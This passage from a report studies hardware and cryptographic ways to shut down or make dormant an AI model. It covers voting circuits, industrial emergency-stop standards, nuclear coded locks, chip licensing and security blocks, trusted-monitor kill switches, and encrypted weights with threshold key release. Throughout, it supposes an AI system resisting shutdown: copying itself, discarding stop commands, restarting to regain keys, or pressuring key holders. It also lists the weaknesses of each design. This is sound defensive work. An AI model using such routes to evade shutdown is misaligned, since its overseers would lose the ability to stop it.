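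The trade magazine PTQ (2024) likewise describes two-of-three voting as reducing both kinds of error, while simpler arrangements mainly reduce one. If a data centre had 10,000 chips, each with its own voting circuit, the either-of-two rule would produce about 199 false stops per period and two-of-three about three.

A dead-man's switch can use the same rule. If a chip needs approval from two of three issuers, it stops once two of them withhold it. The chip therefore keeps running if one issuer's server fails, but a corrupt issuer cannot keep it running alone.

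This arithmetic assumes that the channels fail independently, but real channels often don't. They may share a power supply, a design error or a badly trained technician. Suppose one tenth of each channel's missed stops come from a cause that disables all three channels at once. That shared cause has a probability of 0.001, and it raises the chance that a two-of-three system misses a stop from about 0.0003 to about 0.0012. Adding more channels of the same kind would barely reduce that chance.

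HSE's remedies include different technologies, separate cables and separate power supplies. Lundteigen also considers different technologies ideal, but notes that identical devices are more common in practice and need extra care during maintenance. The probabilities also don't apply to a deliberate attacker, who would look for whatever the channels have in common.

### Emergency stops on machines

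Factory machines have had physical stop buttons for decades, and the standards for them deal with several of the same problems. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarizes three categories from IEC 60204-1, an international standard for electrical equipment on machines:

- **Category 0** removes power immediately.
- **Category 1** brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes power.
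- **Category 2** stops the machine but leaves the power on.

The 1996 edition of ISO's standard allowed only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. In an AI data centre, cutting the power is roughly equivalent to a category 0 stop. A rough equivalent of category 1 would save the model's working memory first, but a model that controlled the host might use the extra time to resist or to copy itself. A separate timer would have to cut the power even if the save never finished. Halting the chips while their memory stays powered resembles category 2.

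The third edition of ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) requires that a single human action be enough to start the emergency stop, and that the stop override every other function. The machine must then stay stopped until someone resets it by hand, and the reset itself must not start the machine. The reset requirement would be easy to copy for AI systems, and it would rule out servers that reload a model automatically when power returns.

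ISO also expects operators to be able to push the button without first considering the effects. This suits a press or a conveyor belt, where the worker can see the danger and stopping usually reduces it. A data-centre operator might have only a suspicious log entry, and stopping the chips could interrupt thousands of customers' unrelated work. Assigning each stop button to a defined section of the equipment, as ISO's standard does, would limit the disruption. It is harder to design around the risk that, unlike a stopped press, a stopped AI system may still do harm through a copy it left running in another building.

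Even for machines, the standard calls the emergency stop a complementary measure that must not replace other safeguards.

### Safety instrumented systems

A safety instrumented system can stop equipment without waiting for a person. It uses sensors and a controller to detect a hazard and bring the equipment to a safe state. Feldgoise and colleagues cite such systems at refineries and chemical plants as the established form of emergency shutdown to compare AI kill switch proposals against.

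In Lundteigen's example of an oil and gas facility, an ordinary control system regulates pipeline pressure. If the pressure passes a set threshold, a separate process shutdown system closes valves. If that fails or acts too slowly, staff can activate an emergency shutdown system, which can also cut the main power and, in the most severe cases, later disconnects the backup supplies. Each system should have its own sensors, controller and final elements so that one fault can't disable them all, although in practice some facilities share valves between systems.

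The industry also sets numerical targets, called safety integrity levels (SILs), which run from 1 to 4. For functions needed no more than once a year, SIL 1 allows a failure probability from 0.01 up to 0.1 each time, and SIL 3 allows 0.0001 to 0.001. The single channel in the voting example would fall in the SIL 1 range and the two-of-three arrangement in the SIL 3 range, although the grade also depends on how engineers design, test and maintain the system. Lundteigen says SIL 1 and 2 are often enough in the process industry because plants have several layers of protection. Railway signals need SIL 4 because the signalling system alone is responsible for critical operations.

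The comparison with AI is weakest at detection. Pressure is measurable and has a known dangerous range, and a pipeline does not change its behaviour to mislead the sensor. Nobody has a comparably direct way to measure whether an AI model is dangerous. Engineers can also estimate failure rates from years of experience with valves and relays, but a new accelerator lock would have no such record. Designers of an AI shutdown system could adopt the independence and testing requirements now, but a high SIL rating for the hardware would be weak evidence that the whole shutdown would work.

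Stopping does not always make things safe, either. Lundteigen notes that an aircraft's safe state is to keep flying to an airport, and that a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water running. Some chemical plants have to finish a reaction before they can stop. If an AI system were running such equipment, operators would need another way to control the equipment before making the model dormant. A dead-man's switch would be particularly risky without that backup, because a network fault could stop the model at any moment.

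### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent for a key held by a distant authority is the permissive action link, a coded lock on US nuclear weapons. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) describes these locks as an electro-mechanical barrier added to existing administrative rules.

In *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), President Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons that the United States had sent or would send to NATO commands. In an accompanying technical review, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described a lock for aircraft bombs and longer-range missile warheads that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs would get a simpler temporary device, a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug. Kennedy chose the widest programme, which was expected to cost about $23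 million and finish in August 1964.

Wiesner listed four possible aims, in increasing order of technical difficulty:

1. Stop a mentally ill individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements for US control.
3. Prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces during high tension or combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it.

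He thought the available locks would probably stop a lone individual and would deter unauthorized use by troops. The locks could not fully achieve the last aim without further work on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tried to bypass the lock. AI hardware faces a similar range of opponents, from a careless employee to a state with its own laboratories, and a lock that stops one may not stop another.

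It is difficult for outsiders to judge how well the locks would withstand an expert. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University notes that the public record contains little about how they work. The locks' long service shows that a government can build and manage coded locks on dangerous equipment, but it doesn't provide a success rate that would apply to AI chips.

The nuclear locks also had an easier job in some respects. A weapon spends almost all its life unused, so it can stay locked without interrupting anything. An accelerator is meant to run continuously, and every failed renewal costs its owner money. The nuclear lock controls whether a weapon can be used at all, whereas an AI lock may need to withdraw permission from a system that is already running. An AI system might also try to persuade the person who holds the code to release it, which a weapon cannot do.

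Where the code was kept mattered as much as the lock. Wiesner wrote that commanders could hold the code at any level and, if circumstances demanded, release it to the American custodian with the weapon. He acknowledged that releasing it would return the weapon to the readiness and control it had before the lock. A data centre that kept its licence-signing key on site to avoid outages would lose much of the protection in the same way, because an intruder or the AI system itself might be able to reach the key.

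## Shutdown keys built into AI chips

A key kept away from the data centre gives its holder control only if the chips won't run without it. Offline licensing is one way to arrange this. A chip does a limited amount of work for each signed licence it receives, and it checks the licence itself, so it doesn't need a live connection to the issuer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that under a scheme of this kind, described by RAND in a 2024 report, a GPU would fall to 1% of its normal performance when its licence ran out.

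RAND compared its proposal with Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence to use certain functions of an Intel chip. This shows that a manufacturer can sell chips with some functions locked and unlock them later. It is weaker evidence that an AI shutdown lock would hold in an emergency, because someone might spend far more on defeating a lock to keep a powerful model running than to get Intel's features without paying.

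### Licensing with parts the chip already has

O'Gara and colleagues, following RAND, divide a licensing scheme into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence sets how much work the chip may do, the meter counts that work, which could be measured in several ways, and the throttling action slows or stops the chip when the count reaches the limit.

| What the chip counts | What the count tracks |
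|---|---|
| Uses of the arithmetic units | Matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models |
| Transfers to and from memory | Movement of weights, intermediate results and training data |
| Traffic between accelerators | Models spread over several chips |
| Clock cycles or energy | How much the chip is used, whatever it is running |

In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) chose to meter clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely follow the time the chip spends in use. A count of traffic between accelerators would miss a small model that fits on one chip. The meter did not have to distinguish between kinds of work because he wanted to switch whole chips on or off. A chip probably also has several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

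According to Ansari, who draws on RAND's report, NVIDIA's H100 has fused keys and secure boot, and can produce signed reports that a protected area of the host's processor can verify. The chip also has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power. Engineers could add logic that compares one of these counters with a licensed maximum. Ansari considers this the cheapest option but the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters are debugging tools that firmware can access.

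Petrie's firmware design would add the licence check after secure boot:

1. The chip looks in its persistent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence names this particular chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and that the regulator's signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, asks for a new one and refuses to compute.
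4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number and adds the permitted clock cycles to the meter.
5. The meter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

The regulator's public key is part of the firmware file, so the manufacturer's signature on the firmware also protects the key. Petrie's sample licence permits 10¹⁵ clock cycles, or about 7.7 days of continuous use at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

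A power cut erases whatever remains on the meter, but it does not necessarily make this chip dormant. Petrie suggests that a chip could store several licences to avoid needless interruptions. A chip with a spare would find it at start-up and resume work without a new decision by the regulator. An owner could also save up licences, and someone with a year's supply could keep computing for a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes that the regulator demand signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more. For a last-resort shutdown, the regulator would also have to keep the number of spares very low.

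The chip may have little room to record which licences it has used. Petrie guesses that an existing chip has tens or hundreds of unused fuse bits. If a chip has 100 and burns one for each licence, it needs licences of at least 18 days each to last five years, which is a long time to wait for a dangerous system to stop. Each restart also uses up a licence, so a chip that restarted once a week would run out of fuses in less than two years.

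For chips without suitable memory, Petrie describes a more complex alternative. Each time the chip starts, it sends a request containing a nonce, and the regulator signs the request. He suggests the regulator could sign requests from pre-authorized chips immediately. In an emergency, someone would have to withdraw that authorization before cutting the power, or the chips might be running again within moments.

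Petrie thinks chip manufacturers probably shouldn't decide who gets a licence, since they may want to avoid the bad publicity of refusing a customer. They could still distribute approved licences from their existing servers. The owner of a data centre with no internet connection could send the regulator a list of its chips by email and load the licences by hand. To get the firmware onto chips that customers already own, a government could require the update by law or make it a condition of favourable treatment for future purchases. A manufacturer could make it a condition of the warranty.

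In 2024, Petrie estimated that a firmware proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within 12 months in the best case. He thought the job was probably simpler than the limits NVIDIA placed on cryptocurrency mining in 2021, which had to detect a particular kind of work. He acknowledged that these were rough guesses because manufacturers publish few details of how their chips work.

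### Thousands of small locks

The firmware design makes its check in one place, so a single successful physical attack could defeat it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes spreading thousands of security blocks across the accelerator instead. Each block is a small circuit that checks for its own licence and disables one simple operation if it has none. The operation might be adding two numbers, or sending a data packet left or right depending on the first bit of its address. A few failures in these operations can make the whole computation wrong, so an attacker would have to get past most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

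Each block works through the following cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and it will not perform its operation.
2. The block generates a random nonce. Another circuit on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks and sends them to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the issuer approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key held away from the chip.
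4. The block checks that the signature is valid and that the licence matches its nonce.
5. If the licence passes, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
6. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops performing the operation until it receives another licence.

The network that carries these messages needs little protection. Someone who interferes with it can delay a licence but can't forge one, because each block accepts only a correctly signed reply to its own nonce. Petrie would build the issuer's public key permanently into the circuit at the factory, because if the manufacturer wrote it into fuses afterwards, someone could write the wrong key by accident or on purpose.

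A power cut stops the chip immediately, without waiting for the last licence to run out. Because the allowance returns to zero at power-on, the chip cannot run the model again until the issuer grants a new licence. The issuer still has to refuse new requests. If a server automatically signs every request from an approved owner, the chip will be able to run again as soon as it reconnects.

If a licence runs out while the chip still has power, the chip may not stop all at once. Each block counts its own operations, so busy blocks use up their allowance first. Ansari says expiry causes faults that make the chip non-functional, but the chip might produce wrong answers for a while before it produces none, which could be dangerous if the model were controlling machinery. Designers could probably avoid this by having a central circuit halt the whole chip before the first block runs out, and keeping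 the per-block limits as a backup.

Using thousands of blocks also makes a false stop more likely. As an illustration, if each of 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in its locked state, about 1% of chips would contain at least one failed block. In a rack of 72 such chips, the chance that at least one is affected would be about 51%. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use and expects designers to control this risk with the methods they already use for other ready-made circuits on a chip.

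### Checking the numbers

The largest part of a security block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie cites a compact version with about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, this comes to 36,000 transistors, which he rounds to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator adds very little, since one published design uses about 70 transistors.

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of them, or 0.5%. This figure only approximates the blocks' share of the chip's area. Some variants also need persistent memory, and all the blocks need wiring. Petrie says adding thousands of blocks could complicate the physical layout.

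The nonces are 128 bits long, which allows 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, different values. If a block ever repeated a nonce, an old licence would work again. To estimate the risk, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, and two licences per block per day for five years. The number of past licences is then:

10³ × 10⁶ × 2 × 5 × 365 = 3.65 × 10¹²

The paper gives this number as 36 × 10¹², which is ten times too high and would be correct for 10,000 blocks per chip. The error doesn't affect the conclusion. With the correct count, the chance that a new nonce matches one from a past licence is about 10⁻²⁶, compared with the paper's 10⁻²⁵. Even the chance of any match among the 3.65 trillion nonces is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

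Poor randomness is a more realistic concern than bad luck, because a faulty or biased generator could repeat itself much sooner than these figures indicate. Petrie recommends combining the output of several random sources so that an attacker would have to bias all of them.

Under the same assumptions, a million chips with 1,000 blocks each would need two billion licences a day, so the issuer would have to produce about 23,000 signatures every second. With 10,000 blocks per chip, it would have to produce about 230,000 every second. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open problem, and requiring a separate licence for every block makes that problem much larger.

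Petrie estimates that the nonces from each chip would take up only about 10 kilobytes. At 16 bytes per nonce, 1,000 blocks would produce 16 kilobytes and 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. Petrie notes that operators of data centres cut off from the internet might still object, because outgoing data could carry secrets. Nonces look random, so stolen data hidden among them would be hard to spot.

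### Blocks that fail in different ways

If every block on a chip used the same design, one mathematical discovery or manufacturing flaw could unlock them all. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip.

| Design | How the block recognizes a fresh licence | What the block stores | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main design | It matches a random nonce | The issuer's public key | Depends on good randomness and on one signature method |
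| No random numbers | It matches the block's own number and a running count | The public key and about 2,000 one-time memory bits | Needs an outside voltage source to record each licence |
| No public-key cryptography | It matches a random nonce | A 256-bit secret key | Someone who reads the key can forge licences |
| No cryptography | It contains the secret bits that the nonce asks for | 10,000 secret bits | Every licence reveals part of the secret |

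The design without random numbers combines the block's number with a count of the licences it has used. To advance the count, the block writes to an antifuse, an open connection that closes permanently when it receives a high voltage. Daily licences for five years would use 1,825 antifuses. The 2,000 in Petrie's design would leave 175 for extra licences after restarts, or about three a month. A chip that restarted more often would run out of antifuses before the five years ended, and its owner could no longer use it.

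The design without public-key cryptography protects against a future quantum computer, which might work out the issuer's private key from the public one. Each block shares a secret key with the issuer, which uses it to answer the block's nonce with AES-256, a standard encryption method. Petrie estimates that tens of thousands of these blocks would take up less than 1% of a modern accelerator. That estimate needs checking, because the paper gives the area of an existing AES circuit as 20 square micrometres on an older manufacturing process. An area that small would hold only a few dozen logic gates, so the figure is probably a misprint.

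The design without cryptography works like a codebook. The block and the issuer hold the same 10,000 secret bits. The block's nonce selects 50 positions, and a valid licence contains the bits at those positions. Because every licence reveals some of the secret, Petrie would issue them monthly. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which allows for some restarts. Together they would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret.

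An attacker who had recorded every licence would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and would have to guess the other 25, which have 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possible combinations. If the block waited one second between attempts, trying them all would take about 388 days, and the average attack would take half that. This scheme is much weaker than a digital signature, but it doesn't depend on any mathematical assumption, and the attacker would have to repeat the work for each block.

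A chip with both daily and monthly blocks would still stop when the daily licences ran out if it could not compute without the daily blocks. The monthly blocks would be a backup in case someone learned to forge the daily licences.

### A switch that waits for a command

Petrie's designs stop a chip by withholding permission. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis, instead describes a chip that runs until it receives a command to stop. A trusted monitor outside the AI system sends this 64-byte command. The monitor encrypts it and adds a check value that only someone with the secret key can calculate.

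A module on the chip holds the same key and a counter that lets it reject old commands. The module monitors data moving from the chip's caches to its memory, at a point hidden from the operating system and the model. When it detects a genuine command, it disables or slows the chip. The module has no software interface that an AI system could use to bypass it, even with administrator rights on the host.

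Forzani wrote the module as a register-transfer-level design, a detailed circuit description that engineers can simulate before making a chip. He tested it with two small GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted genuine commands, rejected repeated ones and switched states correctly. Checking a command took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly one microsecond if the chip runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second.

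Forzani's module takes up less than one part per million of the GPU's area. On a chip with 80 billion transistors, one part per million would be about 80,000 transistors, or two of Petrie's security blocks. Petrie's design is therefore larger mostly because it uses thousands of copies of its block. Using a single module saves area, but it gives an attacker one target instead of thousands.

Delivering the command may be harder than checking it. The command has to pass through the same memory as ordinary data, where an AI system might recognize and block it. Forzani tried to hide it in normal-looking sentences by encoding its bytes in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent a text's meaning. To recover the command, the computer had to run the sentences through a transformer, the type of neural network that most language models use.

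The disguise was not good enough, because a program that measures how predictable a text is could detect the sentences, and the decoding program behaved differently from normal use of a model. An AI system that noticed either sign could try to keep the chip running by discarding the command before it reached the module. The one-microsecond figure leaves out the time needed to decode the sentences. A separate wire from the monitor to the module would probably be faster and would not need a disguise.

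Another disadvantage is that the chip stores a secret key. Someone who extracted it could forge commands, and might be able to restart a stopped chip, because the same kind of command appears to switch the module both on and off. Petrie's main design avoids this problem by storing only a public key.

*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), another Princeton senior thesis, proposes slowing a model by restricting the GPU's shared memory, a small, fast memory close to the GPU's cores. Shared memory is made up of banks that can supply data at the same time. Malek cut different parts of the memory system in a simulated GPU and found that removing these banks limited performance effectively, because data reached the cores more slowly. The thesis includes a circuit design that can remove banks while the GPU is running.

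The public abstract gives no figure for the slowdown, and Princeton makes the full thesis available only on computers in one of its libraries. However large the slowdown, this is throttling, so it could give people more time to act but could not make the model dormant.

### How close the designs are to working hardware

Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI on a four-step scale: "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" and "speculative". Off-switches built into chips fall under "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Licensing that builds on the security features of existing chips is "near-term", but only if it doesn't have to withstand a government with physical access to the hardware. Schemes in which several parties must approve a large training run are "speculative".

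Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, six days before the date on the two Princeton theses. Forzani's simulation goes a step further than a design on paper, but it does little to change the rating because TinyGPU and VortexGPU are far simpler than an H100, and a simulation cannot show how heat, ageing or physical interference would affect a manufactured module.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) describes a design with one hardened security module per chip, which would block the chip if its licence or firmware was out of date. CNAS estimates that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to develop it. It expects the licence check to need only moderate effort, with most of the difficulty in making the hardware resist tampering or reveal it. Ansari adds CNAS's figure of a further four years for the chips to become widespread, for a total of five and a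 half to eight years.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) reach a similar range in *Part II* of their study of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add the new circuits to all leading accelerator designs, and that older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for developing the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work. If a manufacturer had started at the end of 2026, the change would be complete between late 2030 and late 2034.

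Onni Aarne is an author of both estimates, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. The figure for replacing older chips comes from the research institute Epoch AI and assumes the supply of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace. If growth slows, older chips will matter for longer.

Even at the end of the longer estimate, some AI systems might still run without locks, because chips that are too slow to train the newest models can still run existing ones. A model that escaped its operators' control, or a person who had stolen its weights, could use older accelerators that never had security blocks. The locks would still be useful in the data centres where companies train and run their largest models, but the older chips would need some other form of control.

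Petrie and Aarne describe options that would be quicker to deploy. A separate company could make a device that fits into a spare server slot, or replace the network card or management controller with a version that enforces the rules. This would need less help from the accelerator's manufacturer, but an attacker could disconnect an added part more easily than a circuit inside the chip. Firmware would be quicker still, but it would have to rely on whatever protection the chip already has.

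CNAS recommends introducing the mechanisms in stages. Manufacturers would begin with firmware licences on chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling, then add hardware that reveals tampering, and later try to prevent tampering. This seems sensible for a shutdown mechanism too, because operators could learn how often licences fail to arrive before they depend on locks that are harder to bypass. Ansari warns against waiting too long, since a few companies make almost all advanced chips, which may not last.

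In September 2026, NVIDIA announced Nvidia Sentry, which one headline called a hardware kill switch (Lacsina, 2026, *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*). Sentry runs on NVIDIA's BlueField data processing units, which are separate from the accelerators, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry*. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate a suspicious agent within milliseconds and that the wider security platform could have stopped the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

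That claim comes from NVIDIA itself. Sentry isolates an agent rather than licensing the chip, so the accelerator can keep running after the agent is cut off from other machines. Sentry shows that NVIDIA is willing to put safety controls on hardware outside the system they monitor, and a quick quarantine could give people time to decide whether to withhold a licence or cut the power.

Accelerator makers have reasons to avoid going further. Sharma writes in *'Kill switch'*, a November 2026 column in India's Business Standard, that chips sold on the general market usually have no kill switch and that the prospect of one worries governments that depend on foreign suppliers. Ansari likewise expects many states to reject a switch under another country's control. CNAS suggests that the US Department of Commerce could guarantee export market access to firms that build in the required security features,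 which would give them a commercial incentive without direct public funding.

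## Encrypting the model's weights and dividing control of the key

Some dormancy keys control whether anyone can read the model, whereas a chip licence controls whether a machine can compute. The operator stores only an encrypted copy of the weights, and someone outside the system holds the decryption key. If the key holder refuses to supply it, the operator can't load the model, but the accelerators can still run other models.

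This lock doesn't require new chips, and companies already sell most of the parts. Its main weakness as a shutdown mechanism is that the machine needs the key only when it loads the model.

### How the key reaches the machine

Operators commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a master key encrypts the data key. They can store the encrypted data key on the same disk as the weights, because nobody can use it without the master key. The master key stays in a key-management system, ideally inside a hardware security module, which is a hardened device that stores keys and uses them without revealing them. The module processes only the short data key rather than hundreds of gigabytes of weights.

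The key-management system also has to verify what is requesting the key. It relies on attestation, a signed report from the hardware on the code it is running. That code runs in an enclave, an isolated environment whose memory the host's operating system can't read. On NVIDIA's H100, Gu and colleagues found evidence that a processor called SEC2 produces the accelerator's report. SEC2 signs the report with a key derived from identities embedded in the silicon.

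Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by a security company and an AI developer, describes an exchange along these lines:

1. The operator copies the encrypted weights to the machine and starts the enclave.
2. The enclave puts a temporary public key in its attestation report, which the hardware signs.
3. The enclave sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key-management system.
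4. The key-management system checks the signature and checks that the report describes an approved program.
5. If the report passes, the system decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads the model.

The host passes these messages along but can't read the data key, because only the enclave has the temporary private key.

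Attestation shows which program is running but not whether the model is safe, so a dangerous model in an approved enclave would still receive its key.

### Where the weights become readable

Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider them too immature for models of this size, so the accelerator has to work on decrypted weights.

The H100 does not encrypt its memory but controls which programs may read it. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that encrypting this memory would slow every access to it. Sources disagree about NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says it encrypts its memory, while *CloakLM* says both generations leave the weights unencrypted and rely on access control. Encryption matters if someone attacks the memory physically, but it makes little difference to a shutdown, since a running accelerator can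 read its weights either way.

*Tessera* (2026) proposes a different arrangement for accelerators in devices outside data centres. The weights stay encrypted in main memory, and a circuit decrypts them as they stream into the processor. The key is stored in that circuit's registers. If an outside party could clear those registers, the chip would lose access to the weights almost immediately, which would stop a model that was already running.

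*Tessera* doesn't appear to give anyone outside the device that power. The developer encrypts the model's key for one device, whose private key is stored in its fuses. Once the device has the encrypted key, it could probably recover the model's key after every restart without anyone's approval.

### Shutting down with the key

With the data-centre design, a shutdown would take four steps:

1. **Refuse.** The key holder tells the key-management system to reject all further requests for this model's key.
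2. **Clear.** Operators cut the power to every machine that has loaded the model. This erases the readable weights and the decrypted data key.
3. **Check.** Someone confirms that only encrypted copies remain.
4. **Restore.** Operators turn the machines back on for other work. If one of them tries to load the dormant model, it asks for the key and gets a refusal.

The refusal to release the key has to come before the power cut, or a server that restarts automatically could obtain the key again. The power also has to stay off long enough for the memory to lose its contents, a precaution Petrie and Aarne mention in describing how to reset accelerators. Operators could use the log of key releases to find the machines that received the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend keeping this log to trace illicit use.

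Refusing the key does not by itself stop a model that has already loaded. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that, for particularly risky models, the key-management system could stay offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. A model protected this way could keep running for weeks after its last contact with the key holder. Suppose a data centre restarts each server every 30 days, on a staggered schedule. If the key holder refused all requests and nobody cut the power, half the servers would still be running the model after 15 days.

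NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a reference design for running a company's private model on someone else's machines, in which the model provider controls the key and the platform operator controls whether the machines run. Making the model dormant requires both organizations, because the provider can't stop a loaded copy and the operator can't prevent the provider from releasing the key again after a restart. This is slower than a single switch, but an AI system trying to keep running by restarting would need help from both. The protection is weaker when a developer runs its own model in its own data centre, because one set of stolen administrator credentials might give access to both controls.

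A key holder could narrow the gap by releasing the key only to an enclave program that erases the weights unless it keeps receiving fresh approval. Attestation would let the holder check that the program has this feature. This would be a dead-man's switch in software, so a flaw in the program or its timer could leave the model running.

### Where the key should live

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three locations for the key-management system. Their concern is theft, and a shutdown changes the ranking.

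The most convenient place to keep the key is with the cloud company that also runs the model. But an intruder who took over the model owner's administrator account could gain access to the key with a simple policy change. An AI system with control of the same account could presumably do this too, reversing a refusal to release the key.

The model owner could instead run the key-management system on its own separate machine. Someone who has taken over the cloud account could then no longer make such policy changes, but the owner would have to build the system securely and protect its connection to the enclave. This option seems the best of the three for a shutdown, provided that the AI system has no access to that machine.

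The remaining choice is to generate and keep the key inside the enclave. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels for model weights effectively require this. It protects well against theft, but an outsider cannot withhold a key that never leaves the machine. Some enclaves also lack persistent storage and would have to keep the key in working memory. Cutting the power would then erase the key along with the weights, and unless another copy existed, the model would be destroyed rather than left dormant.

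### One unencrypted copy is enough

Withholding the key has no effect on a copy that was never encrypted. Such copies are likely to exist, because developers usually finish training a model before they encrypt it for use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that this leaves readable weights outside the enclave, and that insecure backups can also defeat the protection. They suggest either destroying the readable weights after encryption or training the model inside an enclave.

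Training a model inside an enclave is harder than running a finished one there. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says enclave training requires larger infrastructure changes and makes it harder for engineers to debug and train models. This gives researchers a practical reason to keep unencrypted copies of the weights.

Copying a model doesn't take long. The 810 gigabytes of the largest Llama 3 model would cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link in about 11 minutes. Earlier versions saved during training also matter if they are nearly as capable as the final one. Encryption can't make a model dormant if its developer has published the weights, as Meta did with Llama 3.

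A key holder would therefore need an inventory of every readable copy, but the inventory would miss any copies that nobody knows about. This method is most convincing for a model that has been kept inside enclaves since training began.

### What companies offered by 2026

Confidential computing (running code in attested enclaves) was limited on accelerators in 2025. In July, Gu and colleagues could not use it across several GPUs on their test server. In September, *Confidential LLM Inference* reported that only Microsoft's and Google's clouds offered confidential H100s as a production service, and that the direct links between H100s were unprotected. No cloud company yet offered it on NVIDIA's newer B100. These limits mattered because the largest models don't fit on one accelerator.

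Confidential computing can now span several GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system with encrypted links between several accelerators, where each GPU releases the keys for its confidential session only after the attestation checks succeed. This makes Ansari's assessment from April 2026, which called the lack of multi-GPU support the technology's central limitation, out of date. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, NVIDIA also advertises confidential computing for an entire rack of its newest Rubin accelerators.

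Companies also sell the key-release part. The data-security firm Fortanix (2025) announced a platform with NVIDIA in which a hardware security module controls the release of keys. The AI developer Cohere offers a service called Model Vault Encrypted, although Cohere's *Security Model* describes its goal as hiding customers' prompts and the model's replies. The design papers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind explain how enclaves could protect weights, but they are weak evidence of how either company protects the models it runs today.

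These documents present the technology as a way to keep weights and data confidential. Their accounts of key release don't describe withdrawing the key to shut a model down. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* comes closest when it calls an encrypted model "inert" until it reaches attested hardware, but it is describing how to protect a company's property in transit. Using the key to keep a model dormant is an inference from how the mechanism works.

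According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design does not protect against physical attacks or a compromised key-release administrator. A company worried about thieves might accept that and screen its administrators carefully. But in a last-resort shutdown, the administrator is the person an AI system or its allies would have most reason to deceive or threaten.

### Dividing the key among several holders

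Threshold control reduces dependence on any one person. The organizers choose *n* holders and require any *k* of them to cooperate. Under a 3-of-5 rule, decrypting the model's weights takes any three of the five holders.

One method, secret sharing, splits the key itself. For a 2-of-3 rule, the key can be the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Suppose the key is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step. The three holders receive its heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and reveal the 7. One point alone doesn't, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. A 3-of-5 rule uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic in which fewer shares than the rule requires reveal nothing about the key.

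Secret sharing leaves the key vulnerable when the holders combine their shares, because the complete key then exists in one place and whoever controls that place can copy it. Combining the shares inside a hardware security module would reduce this risk.

The other method leaves the key whole and counts signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for approving firmware updates this way. It ignores signatures from unknown signers, counts each authorized signer only once, checks each signature against the signer's public key and accepts the update when it has *k* valid ones. A hardware security module could apply the same test before releasing a model's key. Nobody would have to assemble the key from pieces, but the module would store the whole key, so the signers would have to trust the module.

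#### Choosing the threshold

Suppose five holders must approve each renewal of permission to run the model, and each can be reached with probability 0.9. Under a 3-of-5 rule, renewal succeeds if three, four or five of them respond:

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991

The 10 and the 5 count the ways to choose three and four holders out of five. Renewal succeeds 99.1% of the time, compared with 90% for a single holder. If an attacker can compromise each holder with probability 0.05, the same calculation gives a 0.12% chance of obtaining three shares, compared with 5% for a single holder.

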